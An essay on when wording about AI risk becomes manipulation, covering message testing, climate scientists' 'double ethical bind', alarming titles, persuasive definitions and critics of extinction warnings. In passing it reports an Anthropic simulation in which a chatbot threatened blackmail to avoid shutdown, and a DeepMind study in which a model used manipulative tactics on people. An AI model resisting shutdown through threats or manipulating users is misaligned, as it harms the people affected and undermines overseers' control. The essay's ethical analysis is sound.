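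AI developers need a definition of manipulation that they can use to test their systems. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts and sound reasons that the person can examine. On this view, a manipulative attempt wrongs people even if it fails, because it doesn't respect their judgment.

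In nine studies with 10,101 participants, researchers had a model argue with people in the United States, Britain and India about public policy, finance and health. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how likely it was to change people's minds. So the small effects in most wording experiments don't excuse a manipulative message. Nor does a large effect prove manipulation, such as the 32-point drop in approval of a nuclear strike that Koch and Wells produced by describing what the weapon does to people.

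### The case against choosing words for their effect

Many campaigners test messages before they use them. On the definitions above, there is a serious argument that this is manipulative:

1. The campaigner picks one of two accurate wordings because a test shows that it moves more people.
2. Both wordings give people the same facts, so the people who moved did not get a better reason.
3. Deliberately moving people by something other than reasons gets round their judgment.
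4. Influence that gets round people's judgment is manipulation.

If all four premises hold, the campaigner has manipulated everyone whose judgment shifted. The philosopher Claudia Mills describes manipulators as people who treat reasons as levers and don't care whether a reason is good as long as it works. A MaxDiff ranking doesn't help a campaigner tell good reasons from bad ones.

The fact that no wording is neutral is a common defense against the charge of manipulation, but it doesn't entitle a speaker to influence people however they like. A surgeon has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, and one who gives both must put one first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He takes the opportunity to bump a rival candidate out of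 the door just as it closes. Jones couldn't avoid all contact, but that doesn't excuse him for deliberately knocking his rival off the train.

The reply does show that speakers can't have a duty to find a neutral phrase. Their duty must concern their reasons for choosing their words. One surgeon may say "90 per cent survive" because patients tend to overestimate the danger, and another because the hospital earns more when patients agree to the operation. The words and their effect are the same, but only the first surgeon is trying to help patients judge the operation correctly.

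Another reply is to challenge premise 2. Through information leakage, listeners can learn something true about what a speaker knows from the speaker's choice between two equivalent descriptions. But this works only if speakers choose their words because of what they know. In the earlier invented example, a patient who heard doctors say "mortality rate" reasonably raised their estimate of the chance that the treatment was unusually deadly from one in two to two in three. Suppose instead that a campaigner always says "mortality rate" because it tested well. The choice of term then carries no information, so the patient's estimate should stay at one in two. A patient who doesn't know about the testing will still raise the estimate to two in three, drawing a false conclusion even though the statistic is true.

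Premise 3 is also too strong, because emotion can help people understand. Someone who knows that smoking kills but feels nothing about it may not have grasped the fact. Sunstein accepts that a graphic warning on a cigarette packet may not be manipulative if people understand the risk better after seeing it. But suppose officials warn that skipping some precaution will "triple" the risk of dying from heart disease, when the risk rises from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. He counts this as mild manipulation, because "triple" alarms people far more than the two figures would. He is less concerned about a message that stresses losses instead of gains, since people can still work out the overall effect for themselves. By this reasoning, someone who warns that a new AI model "triples" the risk of an engineered pandemic should also give the risk before the increase.

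The argument therefore doesn't justify condemning message testing in general, but testing does remove a safeguard. A writer who picks the word with the highest score hasn't yet considered whether it is accurate, a check that helps even though writers can get it wrong.

### Schneider's double ethical bind

Climate scientists argued about this long before AI researchers did. Schneider (1988), an editorial in *Climatic Change*, describes a "double ethical bind" in which scientists' loyalty to the scientific method fills their public comments with caveats, but most also want to make the world a better place, and talks full of caveats get little attention. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist, was blunter in a magazine interview the following year. He said scientists needed media coverage to win public support, so they had to "offer up scary scenarios" and say little about their doubts. He said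 each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added that he hoped this meant being both.

His critics made the quotation famous by shortening it. According to ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009), a Detroit News editorial cut parts of the passage, including his hope that scientists could be both honest and effective, which made Schneider seem to recommend the behaviour he was complaining about. Someone also inserted the sentence "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", which the American Physical Society showed in brackets when it printed the passage in its newsletter in 1996. Even without the insertion, readers of the shortened version would have formed a false belief from words Schneider really had spoken. Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) uses a similar trick as a test case: a political advertisement that quotes an opponent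 accurately but out of context.

Schneider thought scientists could escape the bind by stating how sure they were. In *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Schneider (2010) recommended that experts try to agree on a degree of confidence for each important conclusion. He also advised scientists to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to write longer, more detailed pieces for anyone who wanted them.

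Scientists can also mislead people by being too calm. Some researchers believe that fear doesn't motivate people to deal with slow, long-term problems. According to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, this belief may lead them to play down the worst cases to keep the public hopeful, which puts them in a "reverse double ethical bind".

Robert Keohane, Melissa Lane and Michael Oppenheimer gave an example of misleading caution in a 2014 article on communicating under uncertainty. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range left out the possibility that ice sheets would start to flow into the sea faster, because scientists could not yet estimate it. The panel stated the omission, but a reader who saw only the numbers could easily have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case. Keohane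 and his colleagues ask scientists to be honest, precise, relevant to their audience, open about how they reached their conclusions, and specific about how uncertain those conclusions are. They accept that some of these aims have to give way to others, so a speaker may give up some precision to be understood, but they regard honesty as valuable in itself.

Most philosophers agree that manipulation is sometimes justified, and someone who expects AI to kill everyone may think a little manipulation is justified to prevent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an FBI interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Unlike the interrogator, a campaigner usually has honest alternatives and may be wrong about the danger. The gain is also likely to be small. Changing a word usually moved opinion by a few points at most, and the one reliable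 effect of "climate emergency" in Feldman and Hart's experiment was to make the news seem slightly less credible. A campaign that loses its reputation for honesty may also struggle to get people to believe its next warning.

### Four tests for a wording

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about any wording.

1. Does it lead people to believe something false? Sunstein gives the example of an airline that truthfully advertises a ticket for "just $199" but doesn't mention $100 in extra fees. This is deception without a lie.
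2. Would it still work if the speaker explained why they chose it? Hidden influence fails this test. But passing is not enough, because a cinema that announced its subliminal advertisements in advance would still be wrong to show them.
3. Would the speaker accept it from the other side? The political theorist Keith Dowding argues that democratic persuaders should not appeal to reasons they don't accept themselves. People who object to a technique only when their opponents use it are probably breaking this rule.
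4. Does it hide uncertainty? A speaker who is 20 per cent sure should not sound certain, and one who is worried should not sound calm.

Whether accurate but vivid wording is manipulative often depends on who is speaking and who is listening.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute titled their 2025 book about superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that they are not exaggerating for effect. A lie is usually defined as a statement the speaker doesn't believe, so the title is not a lie even if its prediction is wrong.

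Someone who reads only the title could still misunderstand it, perhaps by thinking that "it" means the next version of ChatGPT. But publishers expect readers to open a book, and the first pages make clear that "it" means a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding.

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves no room for doubt, which fairly reflects the views of Yudkowsky and Soares but not those of most researchers. In Katja Grace's 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. A campaigner who agrees with that estimate but uses the title as a slogan claims far more certainty than they have.

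Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs a research non-profit, uses a warning that most worried people could give honestly. He told an audience of video creators that he says to strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die." The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that this gets their attention, unlike technical phrases such as "recursive self-improvement". The sentence is as vivid as the book's title, but by saying "think" and "might" he shows listeners that he isn't certain.

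The title passes the disclosure test because Yudkowsky and Soares could openly say that they want to alarm people about something they believe. For the third test, we can imagine a rival book called *If Nobody Builds It, Millions Die*, by someone who expects AI to cure cancer. If that title seems like emotional blackmail, the same objection may apply to the real one.

Trippenbach and colleagues criticise the title for a different reason. They expect it to catch people's attention but make most of them defensive, so that they dismiss the message. If so, Yudkowsky and Soares face Schneider's problem in reverse, because saying what they honestly believe may be less persuasive than making a milder claim.

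The title of a YouTube video about AI is a clearer case of misleading wording. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video about the Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot threatened blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. It then received 10 million views. The events took place in a simulation with invented people. Millions more people probably saw only the title, and some of them may now believe a chatbot has tried to kill a real person. Adding "in a test" would have removed that risk, though the video might have received fewer views.

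### Comparing AI with nuclear war

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which named extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, compares how much attention the dangers deserve. It doesn't claim that they are equally likely or that scientists understand them equally well. Many listeners miss that distinction, which may be why some people in the Rethink Priorities survey objected to the comparison.

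The dangers of nuclear weapons and AI differ most in the evidence for them. Nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities, and physicists can calculate what today's weapons would do. Nobody has seen an AI system cause a catastrophe on that scale, and researchers disagree about how it would happen. A speaker who compares the two to make the AI risk sound equally well established is hiding that uncertainty. The speaker can avoid this by saying that an AI catastrophe would be as bad as nuclear war if it happened, but that we know less about how likely it is.

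Comparisons from both sides are open to fair objections. People who want fewer rules like to compare AI with electricity, and someone worried about extinction would point out that electricity doesn't pursue goals. Horowitz and Kahn point out that AI, unlike nuclear technology, has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Both sides can use comparisons honestly if they state which similarity they mean.

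### Calming definitions and the word "lab"

A definition can also push people towards a conclusion. In 1938 the philosopher Charles Stevenson described "persuasive definitions", in which a speaker gives a familiar word a new meaning while keeping the feelings people attach to it. Suppose a community admires "culture", meaning wide reading and good manners. Someone who cares more about imagination announces that "true" culture is imaginative sensitivity, hoping the admiration will transfer to it. Stevenson noticed that such speakers often use the words "real" or "true".

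Arguments about "AI safety" often follow this pattern. One advocate may say that real AI safety means stopping biased hiring software, and another that it means preventing extinction. Both want people's approval of safety to transfer to their own priority, and neither is describing how people use the phrase.

The FrameWorks Institute defines AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data and has no awareness. Many people fear a machine with a mind, so this definition removes what they were afraid of. But it could also lead readers to infer, falsely, that a system without consciousness can't act against people's wishes. Warnings about losing control of AI don't depend on consciousness, and neither does an agent's ability to carry out long tasks on its own. The institute's aims are respectable, but if it told readers that it had chosen the definition partly to make them worry less about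 a takeover, many would want to hear the case for worrying. The institute could make the definition fairer by adding that experts disagree about whether such systems might escape human control.

The institute would presumably object if an industry group defined AI as "a tool that helps people work faster", because that definition draws attention away from bias, just as the institute's own definition draws attention away from loss of control.

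"Lab" is a milder case. Even if the word misleads some people outside the field, most writers use it out of habit, and Sunstein thinks manipulation requires intention. The philosopher Michael Klenk instead calls influence manipulative when the speaker doesn't care whether it reveals good reasons to the listener. By that standard, an editor who knows about the confusion and keeps the word anyway is closer to manipulation than a reporter who has never thought about it.

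The test of disclosure is stricter for AI developers. If a public relations officer said "we call ourselves a lab because people trust scientists more than companies," the word would probably lose its effect.

### Campaigning on jobs and children to prevent extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues, whose message test ranked extinction last, want campaigners to use public pressure over jobs and children to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. They cite air quality, biodiversity and energy security as a precedent, since these started as separate issues and came together as "the environment". They think laws passed in response to suicides involving chatbots could include audits, safety tests, legal liability and whistleblower protection, measures that would also help with larger dangers.

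If the harms are real, campaigners don't have to say anything false about AI, but people may still misunderstand their purpose. Some philosophers think this is enough for manipulation. Radim Belohrad, for example, argues that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. But people with different motives often support the same law, and nobody expects a union that campaigns for safer factories to explain all its leaders' reasons.

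Disclosure helps separate the cases. A campaigner might tell a mother, "I want chatbots tested before release because they can harm your child, and also because I think later systems could kill us all." She may find the second reason strange, but the first is still a good one, and the tests would do what he promised. If he instead used the same warning about her child, without mentioning extinction, to win support for a cap on the computing power used in training, she would have good reason to feel deceived when she found out. The cap might prevent extinction, but it would do little about the chatbot her child is using now.

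Trippenbach and colleagues discuss the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. They say that after the death of one teenager who had confided in a chatbot, this tendency leads people to believe such deaths are more common than they may be. They then recommend vivid stories of present harm to make AI a public priority, "regardless of how common they may be". This part of their advice is harder to defend because it comes close to planning for people to overestimate a danger, which would count as exploiting a cognitive bias under Akbulut and colleagues' definition. Campaigners can tell the same story without this fault if they also say how many cases they know of, or that nobody has counted.

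Safety campaigners should also imagine someone else using the tactic. Suppose a large AI developer paid for a campaign about protecting children online, mainly to win a rule that its smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow. Most safety campaigners would call that cynical, even if the rule did protect some children.

Trippenbach and colleagues state their aims openly and warn that the plan could backfire if opponents call it a moral panic. That charge would be easier to make if campaigners hid their main concern. Toner suspects that some advocates talk about terrorists when they actually fear an AI takeover, which shows that people in the field have already started to question one another's motives.

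### Honest warning, marketing or hysteria

Some critics think it is dishonest to warn about extinction at all. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI executives with the tobacco companies that responded to evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies do the reverse, exaggerating future dangers to make present ones such as discrimination look small and to make themselves seem the only ones able to control their creations. He points out that executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 did not follow it themselves. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction and then praised voluntary rules that the industry had designed.

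Kayser-Bril has evidence that the executives were inconsistent and that the warning spread, but not that they planned the result. He considers a secret agreement unlikely. The talk of extinction did not keep rules on present harms out of the EU's AI Act, which bans social scoring and restricts biometric surveillance. Negotiators also extended the Act to cover the most capable general-purpose models. Hoes and Gilardi found little evidence in their experiments that extinction headlines reduce public concern about present harms.

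Other critics accuse people who warn about AI of spreading panic. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a post with more than 150 million views that AI developers were "gambling with our lives". An opinion piece in The Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet, calls the publicity an "op" and argues that fear makes Anthropic's product seem powerful and brings regulation that would eliminate its competitors. It also notes that three of the first organisations to promote Coxon's post receive money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The piece objects that Coxon never explained how an AI system could get from hacking a website to destroying humanity, but it concludes that people should take the concerns seriously.

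The link to Tallinn is real but doesn't establish much, because he funded work on existential risk for years before Anthropic existed. A temporary ban on improving AI models, which Coxon said might be necessary, would be an odd thing for a company to want before selling shares to the public. The demand for a mechanism is stronger, because a speaker who asks people to fear something should be able to describe how it might happen, even if the description is uncertain.

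The two groups of critics also disagree about who benefits. Kayser-Bril thinks that talk of extinction protects the industry. But The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that political groups backed by Meta and OpenAI attack the "doomers" for holding back American progress, and that an OpenAI executive blamed their rhetoric for a firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home. Both groups could be partly right, since the same warning might help one developer and hurt another. The newspaper also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised the company. He denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI developers, but thinks many are too close to these companies to propose solutions that would really hurt them.

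A warning can be true and sincere even if it helps somebody's business, as when a company that sells fire extinguishers warns about fire. On Noggle's account, the fear a warning provokes should fit the danger, so the charge of hysteria is mostly a claim about the size of the risk. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million will find Coxon's language manipulative, while somebody who puts it at one in ten may find it restrained, even if they agree on every principle of honest communication. Only evidence about AI can settle that part of the dispute, but the "murder" title was misleading however large the risk is.

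The warners' main defence is that plain words are the honest way to describe a grave risk. Coxon wrote that his post was "not a marketing stunt", and that senior people who choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press express fear in private. If he is right, it is their calm wording that misleads, because it hides how worried they are. One Anthropic employee who supported him was more exact. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent, but said that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about a future superintelligence that AI systems had helped to build. Readers can dispute his estimate, but they can see the number, the systems it covers and the period he means.
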